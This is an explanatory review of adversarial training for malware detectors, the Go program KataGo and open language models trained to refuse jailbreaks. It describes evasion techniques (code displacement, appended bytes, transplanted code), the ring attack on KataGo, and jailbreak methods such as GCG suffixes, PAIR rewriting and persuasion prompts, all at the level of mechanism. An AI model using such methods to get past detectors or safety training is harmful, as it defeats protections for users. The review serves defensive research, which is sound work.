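Developers train a malware detector on files labelled as malicious or harmless. Some detectors work from a list of features. Drebin, a standard list for Android apps, records whether an app requests a certain permission, calls a certain system function or contains a certain network address. Other detectors read the raw file. MalConv, a neural network for Windows programs, takes up to two megabytes of a file, converts each byte into eight numbers and scores how malicious the file looks.

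The developer then chooses the score at which the detector raises an alarm. Researchers often allow one false alarm per thousand harmless files, and at that setting MalConv caught 96% of the malware in one large collection. Both sorts of detector examine a file without running it. Antivirus products usually add other checks, such as watching what the program does when it runs, so an attacker who fools the detector may still be caught.

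### Changing the features or changing the file

PGD, the standard attack on image classifiers, doesn't carry over directly to files, because one carelessly changed byte can stop a program from working, whereas any combination of pixel values is a picture. Similarly, when a detector uses features, an attack can calculate a set of features that no working program has. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from network traffic. If a detector uses the number of connections, the total bytes and the bytes per connection, an attack that changes only one of the three describes traffic that can't exist.

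Researchers distinguish feature-space attacks, which change only the numbers the detector receives, from problem-space attacks, which change the file itself. Problem-space attacks make only changes that keep the program working, such as swapping an instruction for an equivalent one, and take much longer to compute. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 0.002 seconds per example for PGD, a feature-space attack, and 45.3 seconds for an attack that alters the file and runs it in isolation to check that it still works. Adversarial training needs many examples, so developers would much rather use feature-space attacks. Much of the research is about whether training on these attacks protects against real ones.

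Early results were mixed. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) found that retraining on altered malware helped, but adding more of it could make a detector worse again. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences against twelve attacks and found that adversarial training was the only defence borrowed from image classification that worked well.

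### Training on files that still run

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, trained the detector MalConv on files they had altered using three attacks. The altered files still ran. The first attack replaces or reorders instructions without changing what the program does. The second moves blocks of code to a different part of the file and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect. The third adds bytes to the end of the file, where they are never executed. All three use the detector's gradient to choose changes that make the file look harmless.

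The main obstacle was computing time. The replacement attack took 74 minutes per file on average, so a single pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. The researchers limited the replacement and displacement attacks to ten rounds, fixed slow code and spread the work over 13 servers, which reduced a pass to between one and ten days. They then attacked the trained models for up to 200 rounds, with full access to the models, using 100 malicious files not seen in training. The table gives the attack success rates after one pass of training and the share of unaltered malware that each model caught.

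| Trained on | Displacement | Replacement | Appended bytes | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered files only | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| Displacement | 14% | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| Replacement | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95% |
| Appended bytes | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90% |
| All three attacks | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |
| Files altered without regard to whether they run | 67% | 22% | 54% | 86% |

The displacement and replacement rows are averages over several training settings. The best single models reduced displacement attacks to 5% and replacement attacks to 6%.

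Training on one attack gave some, but uneven, protection against the others. Training on displacement attacks helped against appended bytes, probably because both attacks insert blocks of bytes chosen to mislead the detector, but training on replacement attacks did almost nothing against appended bytes. Random changes were a poor substitute for real attacks in training, much as random noise was for image classifiers. Training on random displacements reduced the success rate of displacement attacks only from 90% to 78%.

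To train the model in the last row of the table, the researchers changed the 1% of bytes that most influenced the detector, regardless of whether the program would still work. The resulting files were useless to an attacker, but training on them still made all three attacks less successful. It also lowered the detection of unaltered malware more than any other training in the table. A follow-up paper, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024), describes this training as faster but far less effective. It also reports measurements that can be used to identify the most robust of several detectors with about 20–50% of the usual computation.

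The 2023 study also tested how well the model trained on all three attacks handled changes left out of its training, such as renaming or adding sections of the file. Its robust accuracy was 49%, compared with 23% for the original model, but the attacks still succeeded about half the time.

### Where cheap training attacks helped

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared training on low-compute attacks with training on realistic ones in three tasks. In text classification, the low-compute attack misspelled words ("pKorly" for "poorly") and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. On a set of offensive and inoffensive tweets, the original classifier had 12% robust accuracy against the synonym attack. Training on misspellings raised this to 19%, and training on synonyms raised it to 43%. Synonym training worked about equally well against a second synonym attack that chose its words differently.

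The second task was to detect traffic from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control. None of the examples from PGD, the attack that takes less computation, described traffic that could occur. Training on them still raised robust accuracy against the realistic attack to 100% on all three datasets, from as low as zero.

Training a Windows malware detector on examples from attacks that need little computation barely changed its robustness to a realistic attack. The original detector had 76.25% robust accuracy against the realistic attack. Training on PGD examples gave 76.83%, and training on examples that obeyed some of the rules of the file format gave 75.75%. Using 6,000 of these examples instead of 1,500 made no difference. Training on 1,500 realistic examples gave 95.24%.

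To explain this, the researchers compared the directions in which the attacks moved examples in feature space, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between low-compute and realistic attacks was between 0.88 and 0.97 on botnet traffic and about 0.9 on text, but only 0.39 on malware. The realistic malware attack also made far larger changes. For botnet traffic, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one particular port, so training on PGD examples happened to prepare the detector for the realistic attack.

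The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three tasks. The realistic botnet attack also follows the gradient over the features, so it already resembled PGD. The malware detector was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. A random forest has no gradient, so the researchers had to compute the PGD examples on a separate neural network, which may have made them less useful. This probably doesn't fully explain why they failed, because the other attacks that took little compute didn't need a gradient and failed too.

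### Why published results disagree

Lucas and colleagues got some protection by training on files that couldn't run, while Dyrmishi and colleagues got practically none by training on impossible malware features. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, argue that the results of such studies differ because they use different data, features, classifiers and training settings, and because many of their tests are weak. They spent more than six months training over 1,000 Android detectors, varying these factors.

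In one experiment, neural networks that used Drebin features were trained on different attacks. Training on a realistic attack called PK-Greedy gained 63.6% robust accuracy against PK-Greedy, but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid, another realistic attack. Training on an unrealistic attack gained 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. Training on a realistic attack therefore did not guarantee broad protection, and the unrealistic attack was clearly the better choice in this experiment.

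The choice of features could reverse this. With a shorter list of 379 features, networks trained on EvadeDroid resisted both realistic attacks well. Bostani and colleagues found that resistance depends on how much the features altered in training overlap with those the attacker alters. When a detector uses thousands of features, most of them absent from any given app, a realistic training attack may alter only a few of the features that another attack will alter.

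The type of classifier mainly affected how much the training reduced detection performance. Training on unrealistic examples lowered the F1 score of a linear classifier from 86.1 to 72.6 (F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct). The neural network's score did not fall, probably because it can bend its boundary around the new examples, while a linear classifier has to move the whole boundary.

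Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers report their results. A detector that was already hard to fool can have high robust accuracy after training that did little. Bostani and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement:

> relative gain = (robust accuracy after − robust accuracy before) / (100 − robust accuracy before)

By this measure, realistic training achieved 80% of the possible gain in Dyrmishi and colleagues' Windows experiment, while PGD training achieved about 2%. The two look much closer in the raw figures, which are 95% for realistic training and 77% for PGD training.

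Bostani and colleagues also warn against treating an attack with full access to the detector as the worst case. EvadeDroid uses no information about the detector's internals, but it often beat PK-Greedy, which has full access, because the two attacks can make different changes to an app. Such a result would suggest gradient masking in an image classifier, but in malware detection it may just mean that the attack with less information could make more effective changes.

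### New algorithms and new changes

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) separated the attacker's tools from how the attacker uses them. Every attack in their Android experiments disguised malware by transplanting code fragments from the same collection, taken from harmless apps. An older attack, APG, always adds the fragment that lowers the detector's score most. The REPLICANT program learns by trial and error which fragments to add.

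The researchers trained seven kinds of detector against each attack for 15 rounds, then ran both attacks with full access to the trained detectors. After training on REPLICANT, the average attack success rate was 9.9% for REPLICANT and 16.3% for APG. After training on APG, it was 35.6% for APG and 62.4% for REPLICANT. The researchers attributed the difference to REPLICANT's greater variety, since it tries many combinations as it learns and the detector trains on all of the disguises that work, while APG keeps returning to a few fragments. Protection varied between detectors, and APG still succeeded 51% of the time against one trained on REPLICANT.

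In a second test, the researchers trained the detectors on only half of the fragments. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when it had the same half, and its success rate rose to 91.3% as the researchers gave it the rest in steps. The added fragments were also pieces of code from harmless apps. The training had evidently made the detectors resistant to particular fragments but had done little to protect them against transplanted code in general.

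Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found a similar gap for Windows malware between attacks on features and attacks on files. They used a detector that converts each file into a picture so that they could run PGD on the pixels. The best training against small pixel changes cut PGD's success rate from 100% to 3.2%, but this kind of training left detectors about as vulnerable as before to MalGuise, an attack that alters the program itself. Training on MalGuise cut MalGuise's success rate from 12.9% to 5.1% but left PGD's at 100%. The PGD result matters less in practice, because a changed picture may not correspond to a working file. The MalGuise rates are rough, since some monthly tests used fewer than 100 files.

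### Malware that changes over time

Detectors also go out of date without any deliberate attack, because malware and ordinary software both change, which researchers call concept drift. In the 2024 data that Li and colleagues used, between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. Some of the change is meant to evade detectors. According to *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection with language models, malware authors often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise the code until nothing detects it.

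The usual remedy is to have experts label some recent files and train the detector further on them. McFadden and colleagues tested how this interacts with adversarial training over three years, using 400 newly labelled apps a month. The table gives averages over the period.

| Detector | F1 score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Ordinary training, monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
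| Adversarial training, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Adversarial training, monthly updates with fresh attacks | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates kept the detector useful but gradually made it less robust. When the researchers also generated new attacks from each month's malware and trained the detector on them, it remained nearly as useful and robust as before. But the attacker in these tests learned a strategy at the start and never revised it. An attacker who kept adapting to the updated detector would probably succeed more often than the 0.6% measured here.

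Training on disguised old malware can prepare a detector poorly for new malware. Li and colleagues updated their detector each month with 500 recent files and a fixed set of older ones. Disguising only the recent malware with MalGuise gave the 5.1% attack success rate reported above and hardly affected detection. Disguising the older malware as well lowered the attack success rate only to 3.2%, while the share of unaltered malware that the detector caught fell from 70% to 31%. Disguising both sets also took 77 times as much computation as training without a defence. The researchers think these disguises are too specific to each file for the detector to learn much that applies to later ones.

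### Realism and the kinds of unseen attack

The attacks used in training don't have to produce working malware, but they must change the same features that real attackers will change. A developer can't be sure they do without examples of real attacks, so there is reason to test against several realistic attacks even when training uses ones that take less computation.

All of these studies tested new files, and the better defences held up well against them. New algorithms were harder to defend against, although REPLICANT training protected most detectors against APG, which made the same permitted changes. Against new types of change, protection ranged from partial, in the study by Lucas and colleagues, to almost none, when REPLICANT received the missing fragments. There is least evidence on attacks designed against the defence. Several attacks had full access to the trained detector and optimised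 their changes against it, but they used general methods, and nobody built a new attack around the weaknesses of a particular defence. Malware authors who revise their code until scanners miss it come closer to doing that.

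## Go programs trained against the strategies that beat them

The malware studies did not settle how well a defence holds up when attackers can study it and train a new attack against it. Researchers have tested this several times on KataGo, the strongest openly available program for the board game Go.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Recent versions are already stronger than any human at about 64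 visits.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run the network on any position but couldn't see the weights, so it couldn't calculate gradients. It started against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

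The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Researchers trained another attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of the compute that had gone into KataGo (a later estimate was 10%). The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

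This attacker plays Go badly. On a public server it ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games, and a member of the team who had barely played Go beat it. But Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned its strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional given that advantage would beat practically anyone.

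In this strategy, the attacker builds a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with an easy move, such as capturing the small group inside, but it typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until it is too late, often until one move before the attacker captures the ring.

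KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network miscounts the empty points next to a ring of stones. The safety of a group depends largely on how many empty points it touches. The network seems to add these up by passing information along the connected stones. On a ring, the information can come back round and the same points can be added again, so the group looks much safer than it is. An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. When they changed the colour of one stone so that the ring no longer closed, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, although the real state of the game hardly changed. Large rings are rare in normal play, so a program that trains by playing against itself seldom has to evaluate one.

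### Why Go should be easy to defend

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to repair the weakness. They chose Go because it seemed unusually favourable to the defender. KataGo is far stronger than any human, and the rules limit what an attacker can do, so nobody can introduce a new type of change like the stickers on the stop sign. Nobody disputes who won, whereas people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. Resisting attacks is also part of playing well, so robustness need not reduce ordinary performance, though it usually does in image classifiers.

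Go has a clear goal and the programs that play it are strong, so if adversarial training fails here, neither a vague goal nor a weak model can be the reason. The ring attack was also an obvious first target for the defenders, because even beginners can avoid it once someone explains it.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers had already started on this defence in December 2022. They start a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions in which a ring attack is under way. By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker. In February 2024, the developers added positions from two newer attackers. By May, one attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the other's from 91% to zero at 512 visits.

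Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the original attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. The final version lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. It was still far stronger than any human, though it lost 66% of its games to the version it started from. Google has also used repeated attack and retraining on its Gemini 2.5 models.

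KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and so connects distant parts of the board only through many layers. Wu had suggested that this might cause the trouble with rings, so the researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals. Surprisingly for a novice-level player, the original attacker still won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits, without having trained against it.

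The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program, using the same method as before. If a new attacker started from an earlier one, the last column of the table includes the compute used to train both.

| Defended program | New attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
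| Known positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Same larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Next attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Same attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% | 5% |
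| Nine rounds | Same outside attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All but one of these attackers still used rings. The exception is the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, a mistake a human would not make, and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reported win rates of 91%, 81% and 78% against the three defences. These similar rates don't show that the defences are about equally weak, because the first two are for 512 visits and the third is for 65,536. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits was practically harmless at 4,096.

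The 467% figure is so high because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) and its attacker inherited all the training of the original attacker. The retraining alone took 409 GPU-days, about 73% of the defender's total, so the attack took a lot of compute even without the inherited training. It does show that convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the weakness. The May 2024 result is more worrying because the researchers needed only 293 GPU-days to adapt an older attacker, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo.

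### Why nine rounds were not enough

Over the nine rounds, training the defender to resist known attackers took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues stopped when they ran out of compute, and they consider the slow search for new attacks the main bottleneck.

The attacks were also too similar. Every attacker in the series used rings, which differed in their size and position and in the shape of the group inside. A person who can beat one of these attackers can almost certainly beat them all, but the defenders didn't learn the general idea and instead had to learn each variation more or less separately. The researchers suspect that self-play contributes to this problem, because practising against an identical opponent gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

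The defender probably learned very little in some rounds. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against the defenders they were meant to beat, apparently because their training had got stuck on a weak version of the attack. The ninth attacker later beat all of those defenders, even when they searched deeply, so a developer who had stopped at one of those earlier rounds might have wrongly concluded that the program was robust.

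Adversarially trained image classifiers resisted new runs of the attack algorithm used in their training much better than the Go programs did. This may be partly because attacks on image classifiers take less computation to generate. PGD produces a new adversarial example in a few steps, so a classifier can train on fresh attacks in every batch. In Go, training a new attacker took hundreds of GPU-days, and the defender trained against only nine attackers.

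### Access, more training and more search

The attackers could query a frozen copy of the defender's network as often as they liked, which is realistic for a program that anyone can download. A company that kept its program on its own servers could limit such queries. It could also keep updating the program while an attacker was trying to learn its weaknesses, an approach Tseng and colleagues suggest exploring.

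Limiting access would do less to stop people from copying an attack that someone else had found. After studying the new attackers' games, Pelrine beat the December 2023 version of KataGo by hand. The larger ring attack took three attempts at 4,096 visits. An earlier ring attack, which needed a more exact arrangement of stones, took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The gift attack worked at one visit but failed at 256 and 512, probably because a person can't balance the rest of the board precisely enough to keep KataGo from looking further ahead.

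A better objection is that the programs had too little adversarial training, and that much more might work. KataGo's developers devoted well under 1% of practice games to attack positions, and the defender's own training in the nine rounds used about 1% of the compute behind the final program. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, but they would first need a faster way to find varied attacks. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, which might expose such weaknesses automatically.

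It is hard to tell how close KataGo has come to this. Wang and colleagues retrained their attacker against the May 2023 version and reached a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits. From the trend, they guessed very roughly that reaching 90% would take about 10,000 GPU-days. The May 2024 version had received almost five times as much adversarial training, yet the 293 GPU-days of further retraining brought the attacker to a 75% win rate. Attackers tend to improve suddenly in these runs, so a lack of recent improvement is weak evidence that the defender is safe.

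More search cut the outside attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%, and more training did not improve that attacker. But the next attacker in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the search that KataGo needs to surpass humans. Wang and colleagues tested the original weakness by letting KataGo search a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

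In the news story, which Scientific American reprinted from Nature, Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Later work on another game also suggests that strength in ordinary play is a poor guide to robustness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, although the researchers ran this test only once per program.

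*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the most direct follow-up on Go, returns to the design of the network by alternating convolutional and transformer layers. The researchers started games from 24 positions that already contained a ring and let the original attacker play on. The attacker won 70% of games against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one, which was also stronger in ordinary games. The mixed network evidently judges rings better. But the researchers didn't train a new attacker against it, and the pure transformer had looked even safer until someone trained a new attacker against that.

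## Open language models trained to refuse jailbreaks

Unlike KataGo's defenders, developers who train a language model to refuse jailbreaks do not know every move an attacker could make and cannot always tell whether an attack has succeeded. Most published experiments use openly released models, because researchers can calculate gradients on them and retrain them. Most of these models have between 2 and 32 billion weights, which is fairly small by current standards.

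### Why the method for images does not carry over directly

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can the brightness of a pixel, so they can't use PGD's small steps on words. They have to search among whole tokens instead, and there are far too many combinations to try. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens.

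Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the usual search method, adds a meaningless suffix to a harmful request and improves the suffix token by token. It uses the gradient to list promising replacements, runs the model on many of them, keeps the best and repeats. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) counted 2,570 passes through the network to make one adversarial example this way during training, compared with 20 for a ten-step attack on the embeddings.

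The threat model is also vaguer than it is for images. Two pictures that differ by at most 8 in each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, nearly always show the same thing, so the correct label is clear. A jailbreak may share almost no words with the request it disguises, and many different answers to it would be harmful. Wording is a poor guide to harm, because harmless requests can sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The XSTest benchmark contains 250 such requests. A model that refuses many of them is less useful, however well it resists attacks.

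Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, tried in 2022 to train a text classifier that would almost never fail. A language model continued pieces of fiction, and the classifier had to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, sometimes with a tool that suggested which words to change, and the researchers trained the classifier on these examples. The time a contractor needed to find another failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text. But Redwood was still far from its goal, because half an hour is not long enough to deter an attacker.

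### Training on optimised prompts

R2D2 was the first adversarial training method to make a language model more resistant to a variety of attacks, according to Xhonneux and colleagues. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with the HarmBench benchmark. They used GCG to generate suffixes and trained the model to refuse harmful requests with those suffixes attached. To save computation, they reused suffixes and updated them only every few training steps, but training a model with 7 billion weights still took more than 100 GPU-hours.

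R2D2 stopped GCG almost completely, but partly by teaching the model to refuse requests phrased as commands, as most of HarmBench's are. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the trained model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed to "Could you please tell me a story?" Polite wording also got it to answer harmful requests. Earlier tests had missed this because they measured usefulness without the chat template, the markers that format text as a conversation, and the model refused much less without them.

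### Training on altered embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the slow search by attacking the embeddings directly. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses PGD to add a small change δ to the embeddings of a harmful request x. The result usually corresponds to no real text, so no user could type it. Training then minimises the average of this loss:

> log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

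Here p is the probability that the model gives to an answer. During an attack, minimising the first term makes the harmful answer less likely, and minimising the second makes a refusal more likely. The third term rewards good answers to ordinary requests. Without it, a model could score very well by refusing everything. The attacker chooses δ to make the harmful answer as likely as possible, so this is much the same min-max problem as for images, except that the attacker aims for a particular wrong answer. Because the first term can fall without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely, the researchers set a cut-off below which further improvement hardly counts.

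R2D2 uses nearly the same loss as CAT, but training with it took at least 299 times as much computation. The researchers tested their models on 40 HarmBench requests with three attacks, none of which they had used in training. On Mistral-7B, CAT cut the success rate of GCG from 87.5% to 17.5% and that of AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks by trial and error, from 65% to zero. CAT was less effective against PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's replies. PAIR's success rate fell only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral-7B and stayed at 40% on Phi-3-mini.

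The gains came from the attacks. When the researchers fine-tuned another model, Gemma, with a variant of the method but without the attacks, it became no more robust.

### Two results from a simplified model

Two theoretical papers study how such training carries over, using a linear transformer, a much simplified version of the network behind language models. The model's prompt is a series of solved problems that all follow the same hidden linear rule, and the model must predict the answer to one more. The attacker alters some of the solved problems to make the prediction wrong, which loosely corresponds to adding a suffix to a prompt.

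Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, proved an upper limit on the model's error under attack. The limit depends on √(attack suffix length) / (training suffix length). If attackers make their suffixes four times as long, developers only need to double the length used in training to keep the same limit. This saves computation, because longer suffixes take more of it to generate.

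The researchers then trained five real language models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success rates of the suffix attacks by at least 30% in every experiment. Success rates closely followed the predicted ratio on every model for GCG, but only on some models for two other suffix attacks.

The theory is less useful against jailbreaks that don't use suffixes. PAIR, which rewrites the request, succeeded 84% of the time against the original Vicuna-7B, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token ones. Longer training suffixes apparently didn't improve the defence against rewritten requests. The success rate of DeepInception, another jailbreak without suffixes, fell from 76% to zero after training on 20-token suffixes, so suffix training works well against some new attacks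 and poorly against others.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask why training on altered embeddings protects against attacks made of real text. They gave the linear transformer an embedding step, trained it on altered embeddings and considered an attacker who alters the original inputs. Leaving out fixed factors, their limit on the error is

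> (1 + M ρ² / N²) × (sum of all σ⁴) / (smallest σ⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The attacker alters M of the N solved problems by up to ρ each. The σ values measure how strongly the embedding step stretches inputs in different directions, and ε is the size of the changes to the embeddings during training. A larger ε makes the limit smaller, so in this setting training on altered embeddings provably helps defend against altered inputs.

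This explanation is limited because lowering a limit on the error doesn't necessarily lower the error, and the model solves linear problems, which don't involve harmful requests. Fu and Wang also used the formula to derive a practical method, which adds a penalty during training to make the σ values more equal. The method often gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness, but changing the strength of the penalty made surprisingly little difference, which weakens the case that the theory explains the improvement.

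Their tests also show that such training can make models much less useful. They had a judge model compare each model's answers to ordinary requests with those of an older model. Mistral-7B won 91% of the comparisons before training, 16% after CAT and 29% after CAT with the penalty. Vicuna-7B fell from 77% to 37% after CAT, but only to 65% when the penalty was added. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with the penalty, winning 30% compared with 46% after ordinary CAT.

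### Attacking and redirecting the model's internal activity

A language model passes the embeddings through dozens of layers, each of which produces a new set of numbers called activations. Latent adversarial training (LAT) works like CAT but alters these activations instead of the embeddings. In the version that Casper and colleagues published in 2024, the alterations are meant only to make the model less likely to give the correct response. A later version by Sheshadri and colleagues pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer, as CAT does. The researchers hope that a change deep inside the network can imitate the effect of many different prompts, including ones nobody has thought of.

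Circuit Breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also work on activations but need no attacks during training. The developer trains the model on harmful and ordinary text, comparing its activations with those of a frozen copy of the original model. On harmful text, training changes the activations until they point in a direction unrelated to the original ones, with a cosine similarity near zero. On ordinary text, it keeps them close to the originals. If a jailbreak then gets the model to start a harmful answer, the activations that would have produced the rest no longer occur, and the model tends to refuse or produce nonsense. Because the method targets what the model is about to produce, it is meant to work whatever the prompt looks like.

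### Mixing real prompts with altered embeddings

In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) argue that training on real prompts takes too much computation, while training on altered embeddings leaves the model open to attacks in real language. Their method combines the two. A language model first rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority. PGD then alters the embeddings of the rewritten request, and the model trains on the result. Half of the training batches start from rewritten requests and half from plain ones.

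They tested the trained models with plain harmful requests, the same persuasion attack and five attacks left out of training, including GCG, PAIR and a fixed set of human-written jailbreaks. The table shows how many of 40 harmful requests succeeded with at least one attack, and how many of XSTest's harmless requests the model still answered.

| Model | Training | Harmful requests that got through | Harmless requests answered |
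|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None added | 100% | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 77.5% | 34% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 70% | 51% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 15% | 74% |
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 82.5% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | LAT, published model | 40% | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 25% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None added | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | CAT | 82.5% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MixAT | 7.5% | 47% |

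MixAT was clearly the most robust of these methods, and most of the attacks it stopped had not been used in its training. PAIR, AutoDAN and a third automated jailbreak never succeeded against the MixAT-trained Zephyr-7B. The main remaining weakness was GCG, which succeeded 12.5% of the time. Adding some GCG suffixes to the training reduced this to 2.5% but raised the estimated training cost from about $11 to $80.

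The way the two attacks were combined affected the results. Training Llama-3-8B on rewritten requests and altered embeddings separately left it open to attack on 37.5% of requests, compared with 25% for MixAT. Generating new attacks during training also mattered, as it does for image classifiers. When the researchers generated all the attacks in advance on the original model, the share of requests open to attack rose to 52.5%.

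The false positives are a serious problem. After MixAT training, two of the three models in the table refused more than half of XSTest's harmless requests. XSTest consists of difficult cases, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but people who ask about medicines or computer security might see them often.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) had a similar trade-off. In one training run on Zephyr-7B, the model answered 93% of harmless requests, but attacks succeeded on 97.5% of harmful ones. In another run, attacks succeeded on 52.5% of harmful requests, but the model answered only 38% of harmless ones. Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce the published Llama model's results with the code provided.

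### Natural prompts that the training missed

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, think adversarial training covers too little of natural language. A model may refuse a request that has an optimised suffix, yet answer the same request after a change that needs no optimisation, such as putting it in the past tense or a less common language. They think methods such as CAT are good at finding the worst change near each training prompt, but use too few prompts.

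Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates more prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document. The researchers give it the beginning of a harmful answer and ask for a prompt that might have come before it. They generate 1,000 prompts for each kind of harmful request, keep the 16 that work best on the target model, and run CAT on those. They prove that robustness on generated prompts carries over to natural ones, assuming the generator imitates natural prompts closely enough.

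The tests of DAT and earlier methods used 100 harmful requests from another benchmark. The Best-of-N attack randomly changes a request, for example by adding odd capital letters, until a version works. The Inpainting attack uses the diffusion model to write jailbreaks. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, and its "any attack" column also counts plain harmful requests tried repeatedly.

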